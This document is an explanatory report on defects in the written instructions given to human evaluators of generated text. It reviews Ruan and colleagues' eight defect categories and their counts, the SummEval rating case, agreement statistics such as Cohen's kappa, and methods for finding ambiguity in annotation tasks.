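# Defects in the Instructions Given to Human Evaluators of Generated Text: Categories, Effects and Auditing

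## How people are asked to judge generated text

In human evaluation of generated text, people read what a machine has written, such as a summary or a translation, and judge how good it is. Researchers use these judgments to decide which of several systems writes best and whether a new system improves on an old one. The judges, called annotators, work from a guideline, which is the set of written instructions they read before and while they judge.

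Faulty guidelines may leave a rating scale unexplained or bias annotators towards a particular system. *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines* (Ruan, Wang and Wan, 2024) sorts such faults into eight categories. The paper uses "vulnerability" and "defect" interchangeably, and this report uses "defect" because it is plainer.

### Why people still do the judging

Software can score a text quickly and at almost no cost. The best-known automatic metrics, BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, count the words and short phrases that a text shares with a reference written by a person. But an article has many good summaries, and the reference is only one. van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) point out in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* that a correct but unexpected wording can earn a low score. According to Gehrmann,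 Clark and Sellam (2023), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a text can also score well when it resembles the reference on the surface but differs from it in meaning. They add that a system can raise its ROUGE score by writing more, up to a certain length.

Much of the scoring has since moved to LLM judges, language models that grade texts by following a written rubric. They do not need a reference and handle unexpected wording far better. The objection to using them alone is circularity. In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) argues that a judge that shares biases or training data with the system under test may reward text for sounding like a language model, whether or not it meets readers' needs. Dietz also argues that a better judge model does not fix this.

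Human judgment remains the reference standard, but it is expensive. Gehrmann and colleagues describe a careful protocol for checking the accuracy of generated text in which each 300-word text took an annotator 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30. Few projects can afford that for every text, and most settle for a small sample and short instructions.

### What a guideline contains

The guidelines that Ruan and colleagues took from conference papers average about 248 words, roughly half a page. A full guideline has more parts than that length suggests. Most of them appear in the one that Ruan and colleagues wrote for their own annotators, four college students who looked for defects in other people's guidelines.

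The guideline given to the student annotators opens by describing the task: they will see one guideline at a time, taken from a paper or written by a language model, and should mark its defects. It then defines the criteria, which are the eight categories. Every category except the catch-all "Others" also has a faulty instruction and a repaired version of it. The guideline has no scale because the students answered by ticking labels. In a rating task, the scale would come after the criteria, along with a statement of what each score requires if the author is careful. A guideline for a comparison task would instead say what the annotator should compare and on what grounds.

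If a guideline has several defects, annotators must mark them all. If a defect fits no category, they must choose "Others" and explain briefly. The instructions then give worked examples with the right labels and the reasons for them. The remaining notices tell annotators to complete thirty items a day, submit them before midnight, and whom to ask for help. Anyone whose accuracy on a spot check falls below 80% must redo that day's work.

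Even this guideline is inconsistent. Most of the labels have different names in the step where students choose them than in the definitions. For example, "Unclear Rating" becomes "Lack of Rating Scale". The students' training session may well have cleared this up, but an annotator with only the written guideline would have had to guess which labels matched which definitions.

Definitions matter because two studies can use the same name for a criterion but measure different things. In *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods*, Belz, Mille and Howcroft collected published definitions of "readability" and found that some concern ease of reading while others concern fluency.

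### One summary, from the screen to the score

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected human judgements of summaries that 16 systems produced from the same 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. One article was about a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover. One summary of it gets the facts right but repeats a word, describing the incident as "caught on camera camera camera".

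The annotator's screen shows the article and several summaries of it in random order, including the human-written reference from the dataset. The guideline above them contains instructions to read the article and the summaries, then rate each summary from 1 to 5 for relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence. It defines each criterion in a line or two. Consistency means that the facts in the summary match those in the article. Fluency means that individual sentences are "well-written and grammatically correct".

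Three experts gave the repetitive summary an average of 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency. Five crowdworkers, under the same instructions, gave it 2.8 and 3.2. Fabbri and colleagues conclude that the crowdworkers noticed the repetition and wrongly treated it as a factual problem. That is possible, and the on-screen definition of fluency, which does not mention repetition, would not have helped them score it correctly. But the four crowd averages for this summary are very close (3.0, 3.2, 2.8 and 3.2), which would be explained at least as well if each crowdworker formed one overall impression and entered it four times. Fabbri and colleagues suspect that this happened with the crowd scores in general.

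Each summary's fluency score is the average of its three expert scores, and a system's fluency score is the mean across its 100 summaries. The system scores ranged from 3.65 to 4.94. A single bad summary hardly affects a system's score, since a 1.7 in place of a 5 lowers it by about 0.03.

A fault in the guideline does not shrink in the same way, because the same wording applies to all hundred summaries. If a badly worded definition lowers every summary's score by a third of a point, the system's average falls by the same amount. If it lowers one system's scores more than another's, for example because only one of them tends to repeat words, the systems' ranking may reverse.

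An instruction can directly affect an average score. Fabbri and colleagues asked annotators to penalise summaries for facts that the article did not contain. Many of the human-written reference summaries included links and teasers for other stories, so the annotators marked them down. The reference summaries averaged 4.47 for consistency, below most of the summarisation models.

### Rating, comparing and ranking

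*SummEval* used direct rating, in which the annotator gives each text a number. In papers from two 2018 conferences, van der Lee and colleagues found that the five-point scale was the most common format, with 14 uses, followed by preference judgements, with 10. In pairwise comparison, the annotator sees two texts and picks the better one, and a system can be scored by the share of its comparisons it wins. In ranking, the annotator puts three or more texts in order. Best-worst scaling asks only for the best and worst texts in a set. With four texts, this shows which text is better in five of the six possible pairs, while a full ranking shows it for all six.

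Rating 16 systems on one article takes 16 judgements, while comparing every pair takes 120. A comparison also does not show how good the preferred summary is, since both may be poor. Guidelines for a rating scale need to explain what its numbers mean, and guidelines for a comparison or ranking need a rule for ties.

Researchers have not settled which format gives better data. Gehrmann and colleagues review work that finds rating scales unintuitive and prone to low agreement, problems that preference judgements partly relieve. They also review two studies in which direct rating and ranking put the systems in very similar orders. Some designs combine the two formats. The *SummEval* annotators scored each summary while seeing the competing ones, so a 3 may have meant "middling" or only "middling for this group".

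### Crowdworkers and experts

Crowdworkers do small paid tasks through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Experts have training in the task or the subject. For *SummEval*, Fabbri and colleagues used crowdworkers with at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97% or more, and three experts who had all written about summarisation. The correlation between the two groups' average scores for each summary was close to zero.

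Besides their expertise, the experts had the advantage of a second round, in which they rechecked large disagreements and could see one another's scores. Before that round, they agreed with each other no better than the crowdworkers did. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the experts were right and the crowdworkers were guessing.

Other evidence favours experts for some purposes. Gehrmann and colleagues cite studies in which crowdworkers judged the form of a text better than its content, and translation research in which non-experts missed errors that experts caught. Van der Lee and colleagues warn, however, that experts bring their own opinions and only partly predict how ordinary readers will react.

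How much a guideline needs to explain depends on who the annotators are. Experts can use their training to fill gaps in the instructions, correctly or not. Crowdworkers who have never heard of "factual consistency" have little to go on besides the text on the screen, so the same half page of instructions may be enough for experts but not for them.

### Reliability, validity and agreement

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) uses two terms from measurement theory in the social sciences, reliability and validity, to distinguish the ways scores can go wrong. Scores are reliable if repeating the same procedure gives much the same result. They are valid if they reflect the concept that the researchers set out to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

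Each term goes with a kind of error. One can write an annotator's score as a sum:

score = the score the text merits under the intended criterion + systematic error + random error

Random error is scatter in the scores, caused for example by a lapse of attention or a hesitation between 3 and 4 that could have gone either way. It threatens reliability, but averaging reduces it. If single scores scatter by one point, the mean of four independent scores scatters by half a point and the mean of a hundred by a tenth, because the scatter falls with the square root of the number of scores. Systematic error shifts scores in one direction. It threatens validity, and collecting more judgements does not reduce it.

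A vague instruction can cause either scattered scores or a shared error. Suppose annotators are asked whether a summary is "factually accurate" but are not told whether to check it against the source article or against real-world facts. If they split between the two readings, their scores will scatter. Hiring more annotators does not fully fix this, because the average will fall between the two readings rather than on the one the researchers intended. If nearly all of them take the unintended reading, the scores will scatter little but still be wrong.

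Researchers usually check reliability by having two or more annotators judge the same items. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which they agree, but some of that agreement would arise by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Chance agreement is the sum, over all labels, of the share of items to which one annotator gave that label multiplied by the share to which the other did.

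*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) includes a small check in which a person and an LLM judge each sorted the same 50 failures of a language model into three types. They agreed on 39, or 78%. The judge used its three labels for 40%, 48% and 12% of the items. If the person used them in similar shares, chance agreement is about 0.40² + 0.48² + 0.12², or 0.40. Kappa is then (0.78 - 0.40) / (1 - 0.40), or 0.63, which matches the published figure.

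Kappa's correction for chance agreement lowers the score most when one label dominates. If two annotators each call 90% of texts "good", chance agreement is 0.82, and an observed agreement of 90% yields a kappa of 0.44. Van der Lee and colleagues advise researchers to report the plain percentage alongside kappa, because the percentage is easy to interpret and kappa rests on restrictive assumptions. Basic kappa also treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 as equal to one between 1 and 5, so for rating scales many researchers prefer a weighted version or a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha.

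Low agreement is not always a fault, since readers can reasonably differ over how relevant or pleasant a text is. A defective guideline can also produce high agreement. If the same sentence misleads two annotators in the same way, they will agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1.

Researchers usually check an LLM judge by how closely its scores track human ones. Chehbouni and colleagues criticise this practice because the human scores may themselves be invalid. Some researchers also tune the judge's prompt to reproduce the human labels more closely, as in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026). A fault in the guideline behind those labels can then pass into every score the judge gives.

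## The eight categories and how often they were found

Most papers do not print their evaluation guidelines, so Ruan and colleagues had to search for ones they could check for defects. They began with 3,233 papers from 2020 to 2022 at ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, three leading conferences on language technology. A keyword search for "human evaluation" and "manual assessment" narrowed these to 677, and a second search, for words such as "guideline", "questionnaire" and "screenshot", left 319 that might reproduce their instructions. The researchers went through these by hand and kept the ones about generated text, which gave them 227 guidelines from 202 papers. Of these guidelines, 42 were for summarisation, 36 for dialogue, 34 for question answering and 26 for translation.

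Ruan and colleagues report that 29.84% of papers with human evaluation release their guidelines, which is those 202 papers out of 677. The true share was probably somewhat higher, because the 202 are all papers on generated text, while the 677 seem to include any paper that mentions human evaluation. A paper that published instructions for some other task would therefore count as having released nothing. With these keywords, the share could be at most 319 out of 677, or 47%.

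The researchers also had GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI language model, write 240 guidelines for 12 tasks ranging from summarisation to spelling correction. They discarded one that had nothing to do with evaluation. The remaining 239 average 237 words, about the same length as the real ones.

### The definitions

Ruan and colleagues developed the eight categories by reading this same collection of 466 guidelines. They do not explain how they arrived at these categories or whether they tried any others, but they link each named category to earlier research. For inflexible instructions, for instance, they cite a 2014 paper on crowdsourcing which concluded that simpler instructions tend to get better results.

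The examples below come from the guideline that they wrote for their student annotators.

| Category | Definition | Example of a faulty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical issues | The instructions overlook ethical implications such as privacy, cultural sensitivity, accessibility or misuse of the results. | "Evaluate the comments on this public social media post for sentiment analysis." |
| Unconscious bias | The instructions unintentionally favour or disadvantage certain results. | "How many points do you think system A is higher than system B?" |
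| Ambiguous definition | The description of the task is vague enough to allow several readings. | Factual consistency means faithfulness to "the source", which could be the input document or common knowledge. |
| Unclear rating | The instructions lack standard criteria for the qualities being judged, or a definition of each point on the scale. | "Rate the quality of the website." |
| Edge cases | The instructions give no directions for exceptional cases that do not fit the usual categories. | Annotators pick a factual error from a list of five types, with no advice for a summary that has two errors or one that is not on the list. |
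| Prior knowledge | The instructions assume that annotators already know a subject, tool or principle. | "Evaluate the use of object-oriented programming (OOP) principles in the code." |
| Inflexible instructions | The instructions are needlessly complex or rigid, which makes them hard to follow and hard to adapt to different data. | Annotators give a website's interface one score from 1 to 10 for nine features, from font choices to loading speed. |
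| Others | Any other defect. | No example. The students used it for, among other things, model-written guidelines that were incomplete. |

The repaired versions help show what the researchers wanted. In the repaired definition of factual consistency, "the source" means only the input document, and annotators must mark a summary as inconsistent if it adds anything from outside that document, even if it is true. The repaired instruction about social media comments states that the comments are anonymous and that their authors gave consent.

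### Seven defects in one guideline

Ruan and colleagues also invented a guideline that contains all seven named defects. In it, annotators judge summaries of film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. They see a human-written reference summary first, then three summaries from neural networks, and rank all four for relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence.

The order is a source of bias because annotators know that the first summary is the reference and may expect it to be the best. The proposed repair puts the four summaries in random order, but annotators still learn that one is the reference, so they may try to guess which.

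The task definition is ambiguous because annotators could rank all four summaries against the reviews, or take the reference as the standard and judge the other three against it. The repaired wording specifies the reviews as the standard. A careful annotator might have inferred this from the original wording, which mentions ranking "the four summaries".

The guideline names its four criteria without explaining them, which Ruan and colleagues class as unclear rating. They add a line explaining each criterion, and their lines on consistency and fluency are very close to those shown to the *SummEval* annotators. They do not add a rating scale because annotators comparing summaries do not need one.

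A later instruction requires annotators to score every sentence on every criterion and then combine the scores to compare the summaries. This is merely laborious for fluency, but it makes little sense for coherence, which is about how the sentences fit together. Ruan and colleagues classify the instruction as inflexible and replace it with a judgement of each summary as a whole.

The other three repairs are additions. The original guideline gave no directions for ties, so the new version lets summaries of equal quality share a rank. Annotators had to use Doccano, an open-source annotation tool, without an introduction, and now they get training and a link. They also didn't know whether the reviewers had agreed to this use of their reviews, so the repaired guideline assures them that the reviews are anonymous and that the reviewers consented. This assurance is worth adding only if it is true,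 because rewording the guideline cannot fix a study that never obtained consent.

These seven defects would do very different amounts of damage. Showing the reference first could raise its rank on every item. The missing rule for ties matters only when an annotator finds two summaries equally good. Someone who has never used Doccano will probably ask for help or learn it in a few minutes. The missing privacy statement, however much it matters to the reviewers, would be unlikely to change any rank. In the count that follows, any one of these defects is enough to make a guideline defective.

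### How the students labelled the guidelines

The four students were native Chinese speakers with a certificate in English. They attended an online training session on the categories, then took a test on ten guidelines, five real and five model-written, which the researchers had already labelled. Only students who matched the researchers' labels at least 80% of the time could continue.

Two students then labelled each guideline, and a third settled their disagreements. The students saw real and model-written guidelines in random order. The work took about two weeks. Ruan and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa separately for each label and averaged the results, which gave 0.722 for the real guidelines and 0.737 for the model-written ones.

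Those are good figures for a task like this, but the students did not reach them from the definitions alone. To pass the test, they had to match the researchers' labels. Daily spot checks then pushed them towards the researchers' reading for two weeks, since they had to redo any work that failed. Ruan and colleagues do not specify whether they calculated kappa before or after these corrections. The agreement shows that four people can learn to apply the categories in much the same way. It is weaker evidence that a new reader with only the definitions would find the same defects.

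The average also does not show how well the students agreed on each category, and kappa is unstable for the rare ones. Suppose two students each mark 5 of the 227 real guidelines as inflexible. If they have three guidelines in common, kappa is 0.59, a middling result, but with four in common it is 0.80, which is very good.

### What they found

According to the final labels, 175 of the 227 real guidelines (77.09%) were defective, as were 137 of the 239 guidelines written by GPT-3.5 (57%).

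The category percentages in the chart that Ruan and colleagues published are shares of the defective guidelines, although the caption calls them shares of all guidelines. For real guidelines, the chart gives 48.6% for ambiguous definition and 40.0% for unclear rating. No whole number out of all 227 real guidelines comes to 48.6%, but 85 out of the 175 defective ones does, and the bars for the other categories fit 175 as well. The percentages for the model-written set are also shares of its defective guidelines. The table converts the percentages back to counts and gives each count as a share of all the guidelines in its set.

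| Defect | Real guidelines (227) | GPT-3.5 guidelines (239) |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous definition | 85 (37%) | 66 (28%) |
| Unclear rating | 70 (31%) | 74 (31%) |
| Prior knowledge | 49 (22%) | 6 (3%) |
| Edge cases | 42 (19%) | 12 (5%) |
| Ethical issues | 20 (9%) | 0 |
| Unconscious bias | 13 (6%) | 4 (2%) |
| Others | 7 (3%) | 7 (3%) |
| Inflexible instructions | 5 (2%) | 7 (3%) |
| At least one defect | 175 (77%) | 137 (57%) |

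Ambiguous definition and unclear rating are the most common defects in both sets, with or without the correction. After the correction, a little over a third of real guidelines have an ambiguous definition, compared with almost half in the chart. Defective real guidelines have 1.7 kinds of defect on average, and defective model-written ones have 1.3.

Ruan and colleagues conclude that the real guidelines are much poorer than the model's. The gap is too large to be sampling error, but the comparison is not quite fair. The author of a real guideline can forget to explain the software, data or subject matter of a particular study. GPT-3.5 was writing for a generic task such as "summarisation", with no particular software or data to explain. That may be why the widest gap is in prior knowledge and why the students found no ethical issues in the model's guidelines. The two sets are level on unclear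 rating, where a generic task offers no such advantage. One of the five prompts also warned the model to avoid these defects.

They also conclude that the model is more prone to inflexible instructions, but seven cases against five are too few to support this. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its 57% is a poor guide to what a current model would write.

### How strict the count was

Since one defect of any kind is enough, the 77% depends on how readily the students applied each label. From the published totals, excluding ethical issues because they rarely affect scores would remove at most 20 guidelines, leaving at least 155 (68%) defective. Excluding ambiguous definition could have a much larger effect. The share would be between 40% and 77%, depending on how many of the 85 guidelines with that defect also had another. The exact figure could be calculated from the labels Ruan and colleagues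 have released.

Some of the labels look harsh. In one real guideline, from a 2022 paper by Padmakumar and He, crowdworkers choose the better of two captions for an image, where "better" means "more descriptive and/or figurative". Its final labels are ambiguous definition and unclear rating. Ruan and colleagues object that the guideline does not define machine-in-the-loop writing, in which a person writes with suggestions from a model. But the crowdworkers were comparing finished captions, so they didn't need to know how the captions were written, and knowing might have biased them. Ruan and colleagues also object that the guideline does not specify the criterion. This objection is stronger, because "and/or" leaves it unclear whether a plain, detailed caption should beat a figurative one.

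Another guideline, from a 2021 paper by Kim and colleagues on rewriting sentences, received the same two labels. Annotators rate texts from 0 to 100 using a table of deductions. They subtract 5 to 10 points for a mild error of meaning, such as a wrong pronoun, 30 for a serious one, and 25 for an incomplete sentence. Using a single score for both meaning and grammar is a real weakness, but the guideline still explains its scale in more detail than the repaired examples that Ruan and colleagues wrote for their students.

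The students' own instructions may have encouraged them to be strict. In one worked example, a guideline asks annotators to read two translations of an article and decide which they prefer. The stated defect is that the guideline lacks a rating scale or criteria, and the suggested fix is to score accuracy, fluency and grammar from 1 to 5. Yet in the film-review example, Ruan and colleagues accept that a comparison needs no scale. A student who followed the worked example closely could have marked any plain preference task as defective.

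The students also saw only what each paper had printed. Annotators in the original studies may have had a training session, worked examples on screen, or someone to ask. Ruan and colleagues' own students had all three, or something close to them, and an outsider judging only the written guideline would miss the training session and the researchers' answers. Some of the 175 guidelines may therefore have had gaps on paper that the researchers filled in person, but a reader who wants to repeat the study would still lack that information.

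The choice of papers could instead have made the figure too low. Ruan and colleagues could examine only published guidelines, from papers they found through Papers with Code, a website that linked research papers to public code. Researchers who share their code and print their instructions are probably more careful than average, so unpublished guidelines may well be worse, though nobody can check. Sampling error is a smaller concern. With 227 guidelines, it gives a range of roughly 72% to 83%.

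The 77% is best read as the share of published guidelines in which a trained reader using this list would find at least one defect. It does not show that 77% of the evaluations gave wrong results, because Ruan and colleagues did not rerun any of them with a repaired guideline. A missing rule for ties and a leading question also count the same, although only the leading question is likely to change which system wins.

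### Later counts

Two larger studies have since measured how many papers release their guidelines. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), by Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers at ACL and related venues. Guidelines were available for 34.1% of the tasks. The share rose from 20.1% in 2018 to 2021 to 39.8% in 2022 to 2025. The 29.84% that Ruan and colleagues found for 2020 to 2022 falls between the two.

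The match is less close than it looks, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues included every kind of human annotation, such as labelling data for training, and found that papers generally document evaluation tasks less well than the building of datasets. They also selected papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract, which may make their rates optimistic. When people did the same extraction by hand to check the model, they agreed less on some points, including whether a guideline was available.

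*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure. Mei and colleagues checked by hand 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate longer generated texts, and found task guidelines in 51.8%. Only 28.0% showed the annotation interface or shared its code. Part of the difference arises because Kunilovskaya and colleagues did not count a description of the task in the body of a paper, while Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information at all. In practice, it is hard to decide what counts as guidelines. Mei and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model, whether papers gave guidelines. Its answers matched the human ones for only half of 125 papers, no better than chance, so for this question they relied on the hand-checked papers.

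Researchers seem to be publishing their guidelines more often, though perhaps half of recent papers still omit them. Neither study assessed the guidelines' quality, and nobody seems to have repeated the count of defects on newer papers or with different labellers.

Some researchers have instead used the categories as a checklist for their own work. *HelloBench* (2024), a benchmark for long generated texts, reports that its annotation guideline has none of the seven named defects. For edge cases, for example, it cites a neutral score of 0.5. Annotators can give doubtful cases this score, but they will use it consistently only if they know which cases should receive it. The assessment is also *HelloBench*'s own, whereas under the procedure that produced the 77%, two trained students would have labelled the guideline and a third would have settled any disagreement.

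## Task definitions that say too little or too much

Ambiguous definitions, missing rules for edge cases and inflexible instructions belong together because repairing one can cause another. Adding a sentence to a guideline can help when annotators read a task in different ways, but they also have to interpret the new sentence, and enough additions make the guideline too long or too rigid to apply. Authors write too little much more often than too much. Ambiguous definitions and missing rules for edge cases were both common in the real guidelines, while inflexible instructions were rare.

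### Telling the three defects apart

A definition is ambiguous when annotators can read the task in two ways. Ruan and colleagues give the example of factual consistency with an unspecified "source". Suppose an article mentions Canberra and a summary correctly adds that it is the capital of Australia. An annotator who relies on common knowledge will accept the summary and one who checks it against the article will reject it, but both will have followed the guideline.

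In an edge case, the task is clear but an item fits none of the rules. Annotators given the list of five factual errors know what to do until they meet a summary with two errors, or with an error not on the list.

Inflexible instructions can prevent annotators from expressing what they see, even when they know what to look at. If annotators must give one score for nine features of a website, an attractive but slow site and a site that is mediocre in every respect might both get a 5.

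Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) distinguish ambiguity from vagueness in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. An ambiguous word has several meanings, as "harmful" can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague word, such as "tall", has one meaning with no exact boundary. Choosing a meaning removes the ambiguity but not the vagueness, which helps explain why one repair leads to another. If a guideline specifies emotional harm, annotators still have to decide how much distress counts as harm.

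The repairs that Ruan and colleagues propose have this problem. Ruling out everything from outside the input document settles the Canberra case, but it doesn't settle whether a summary can say that a shop was open for twenty years when the article says only that it opened in 1990 and closed in 2010. Most readers would accept that summary, but a strict annotator could reject it for adding information. A rule about arithmetic would settle this case, but other difficult summaries might need further rules.

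For the list of errors, the repair is to add an "Others" option and have annotators list multiple errors. If a summary gets the same name wrong three times, annotators may not know whether to list one error or three. For the website, the repair replaces the nine features with aesthetics, navigation and functionality. This is easier to follow, but annotators now have to guess whether loading speed counts as functionality, and they still have to combine three qualities into one score. A separate score for each quality would be better.

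The category of inflexible instructions also covers two different problems, rigid rules and difficult language. One worked example for the students asks for a "comprehensive interrogation of the quantifiable parameters" behind an experiment's success, and continues in that style. The example hardly requires anything specific, though the official explanation calls it strict. A plain translation would be short and much too vague.

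### What annotators do with a gap

An annotator who finds a gap in the instructions can stop working or ask for help. Otherwise they must interpret the task themselves, guess what the researchers want, or repeat what they did with a similar item earlier.

Crowdworkers lose money when they stop working. *Clarity is a Worthwhile Quality* (Gadiraju, Yang and Bozzon, 2017) surveyed 100 workers on the platform CrowdFlower, about 36% of whom earned their main income from such work. About half of the workers estimated that up to 30% of tasks were unclear, another 37% estimated 31% to 60%, and the remaining 14% gave higher estimates. Roughly a quarter completed fewer than one in ten of the unclear tasks they met, while another quarter completed more than half. About a fifth used a translator for most of their tasks, so for some workers the difficulty was partly the English. Workers complained about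 vague and blank instructions, but also about "too many words".

These are workers' own estimates. The survey also asked about their strategies for dealing with unclear tasks, but the published results do not show how they decided what such a task meant. Other research offers some evidence that they guess what the requester (whoever posts the task) wants. Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2022), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, describe earlier research in which crowdworkers had a chat window and used it, among other things, to check their theories about the task's purpose. Workers have good reason to guess because, according to Gadiraju and colleagues, requesters who do not realise that their instructions are unclear may mistake poor work for cheating and refuse to pay.

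Repeating earlier decisions is harder to observe. Pradhan and colleagues cite research showing that annotators' interpretation of a guideline changes as they work, which suggests that they develop private rules. If so, the order of the items matters. An annotator whose first doubtful summary is otherwise excellent may let the extra fact pass, and let similar facts pass for the rest of the day. Another who starts with a poor summary may do the opposite, so their scores would differ even though each was consistent.

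The final labels do not show any of this. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually record their answer but not the part of the guideline that led them to it, and proposes that they record both. It would then be easy to find items for which an annotator can cite no rule. But the extra step takes time, and an annotator who has misread a rule will still cite it confidently.

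Asking people whether instructions are clear can miss problems that appear only when someone does the task. Gadiraju and colleagues had workers rate 7,100 tasks from Amazon Mechanical Turk for goal clarity (how clear the desired result is) and role clarity (how clear the steps are). Both averaged 3.76 out of 5, but the workers judged each task from its title, keywords, description and instructions, without doing it. They would probably have rated the question "Is there a dog in this image?" as clear on both counts, although someone labeling a picture of a wolf might not know whether it counts as a dog.

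Across the tasks, clarity ratings did not correlate with complexity, which Gadiraju and colleagues estimated with a statistical model. A complicated task can therefore have clear instructions, and a guideline is not defective just because the work is hard.

### One name, several meanings

Annotators sometimes get little more than the name of a criterion, and researchers use these names inconsistently. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) examined 165 papers published between 2000 and 2019 at two conferences on language generation. The papers contained 478 evaluations of single criteria, under 204 names. Howcroft and colleagues used the definitions, questions and other details in each paper to work out what each evaluation had actually measured, and reduced the 204 names to 71 criteria.

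Some of the 204 names were therefore different words for the same thing, and some names were used for several different things. "Fluency" stood for 15 criteria or combinations of criteria, including grammaticality, readability and resemblance to human writing. "Readability" stood for ten and "coherence" for eight. A reader who compares fluency scores from two papers may be comparing grammar with ease of reading.

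These counts are rough because the papers left out so much. They gave no definition for 279 of the 478 evaluations and no question or prompt for 311, although the annotators may have seen more than was printed. Howcroft and colleagues also found it hard to agree on which criterion a paper had measured. In the second trial of their method, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.12 and 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This makes the exact figure of 15 doubtful but strengthens the general point, because annotators given only the word "fluency" are unlikely to agree more than specialists who had the whole paper.

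Howcroft and colleagues found 50 questions that each combined two to four criteria, for example by asking how grammatical and readable a text is. If a text is grammatical but hard to read, each annotator has to decide how much each quality counts, and the researchers see only the combined score.

### When differing answers are the aim

Researchers leave some tasks open to interpretation on purpose. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, researchers want to know what different people think, so they invite annotators to use their own judgement. In prescriptive annotation, all annotators apply a single view set out in the guideline. A social media company that needs to enforce its content policy would use prescriptive annotation.

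To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two annotators.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 74% | 0.20 |
| Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? Short definition only | 73% | 0.15 |
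| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines made a large difference, but a short definition made none. Annotators given only the definition also tended to disagree about the same posts as those who gave their personal opinion. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with little instruction fall back on their own views.

This is a concern for evaluations of generated text, which often define a criterion in a line or two. But hate speech is unusually contentious, and a short definition would probably work better for grammaticality. The kappa of 0.78 shows only that the annotators applied the same rules, not that the rules were good.

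Röttger and colleagues consider both prescriptive and descriptive approaches legitimate but warn against failing to choose between them, because disagreement among annotators then has no clear meaning. Under a prescriptive guideline, disagreement means that an annotator has made a mistake or that the guideline needs work. Under a descriptive one, it may be what the researchers wanted to find, and a majority vote would discard it. A descriptive study also needs dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item to represent a population, while a prescriptive guideline can never cover everything, however long it is. Röttger and colleagues mention that the rules for Facebook's moderators ran to 300 pages, and that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation.

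The image-caption guideline of Padmakumar and He is hard to classify. They tell crowdworkers that the better caption "is your subjective judgement" and leave relevance to their "subjective choice". Ruan and colleagues labelled it an ambiguous definition, but this openness may well be deliberate. Readers have different tastes in captions, and a strict definition of "better" would replace their taste with the researchers'.

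However, the guideline is partly prescriptive. It defines a better caption as "descriptive and/or figurative" and forbids workers to choose an irrelevant caption unless both are irrelevant. A worker who prefers a witty but irrelevant caption must therefore choose the other one if that one is relevant. The "and/or" also lets workers apply different criteria. If one rewards detail and another rewards imagery, they may choose different captions even if their tastes are identical.

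Padmakumar and He partly made up for this by asking workers for a brief reason. A single word is enough to show whether a worker liked the caption for being descriptive or interpretive, so researchers could count the votes for detail and for imagery separately. The guideline also refers workers to examples, which may have made the criterion clearer.

Whether the wording is a defect depends on what the researchers want to show with the votes. If they want to show that people prefer one system's captions, evaluators should judge by their own taste, but if they want to show that one system writes more figurative captions, they need to ask about that alone. More generally, ambiguity is a defect when the researchers would count one of the answers as a mistake, or when they add up answers to different questions as if the question were the same. Differences of opinion about a single, well-understood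 question are not a defect.

### Letting annotators find the gaps

Authors are badly placed to spot ambiguity in their own instructions, because they already know what they mean. Pradhan and colleagues therefore asked crowdworkers to look for it before any labelling began. Their method has three stages:

1. **Find.** Workers read the task and search the web for an image that would be hard to label under the instructions. They add a short tag that names the difficulty, such as "toy dog".
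2. **Resolve.** The requester picks some of these cases and marks each one as a yes or a no.
3. **Label.** Other workers do the real task, with the marked cases added to the instructions.

For the question "Is there a dog in this image?", 15 workers searched independently and another 15 could see what earlier workers had found. Nine of the independent workers submitted a valid example, compared with 14 of the others, but the number of distinct difficulties rose only from four to six. Some of the finds still surprised the researchers. One worker submitted a Chihuahua with the tag "toy dog", which is how they learned that the phrase also refers to small breeds.

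"Toy dog" is an ambiguous definition because it has two established meanings. A wolf in a task about dogs is closer to an edge case. Pradhan and colleagues' method treats ambiguous definitions and edge cases the same way.

They tested it with three questions, each with two possible requester intentions. Nine workers labelled images under each version of the instructions. The table gives the percentage of labels that matched what the requester wanted.

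| Question and intended "yes" images | No examples | Random examples | Tags for ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog: dogs of any size | 75.6 | 83.0 | 91.0 |
| Dog: dogs and similar animals, such as wolves | 70.1 | 66.4 | 91.0 |
| Fake dog: similar animals | 47.8 | 59.0 | 79.0 |
| Fake dog: cartoons, toys, statues and other objects | 78.7 | 85.5 | 87.0 |
| Toy dog: small breeds | 69.1 | 78.7 | 91.0 |
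| Toy dog: stuffed toys and robots | 92.9 | 96.0 | 96.9 |
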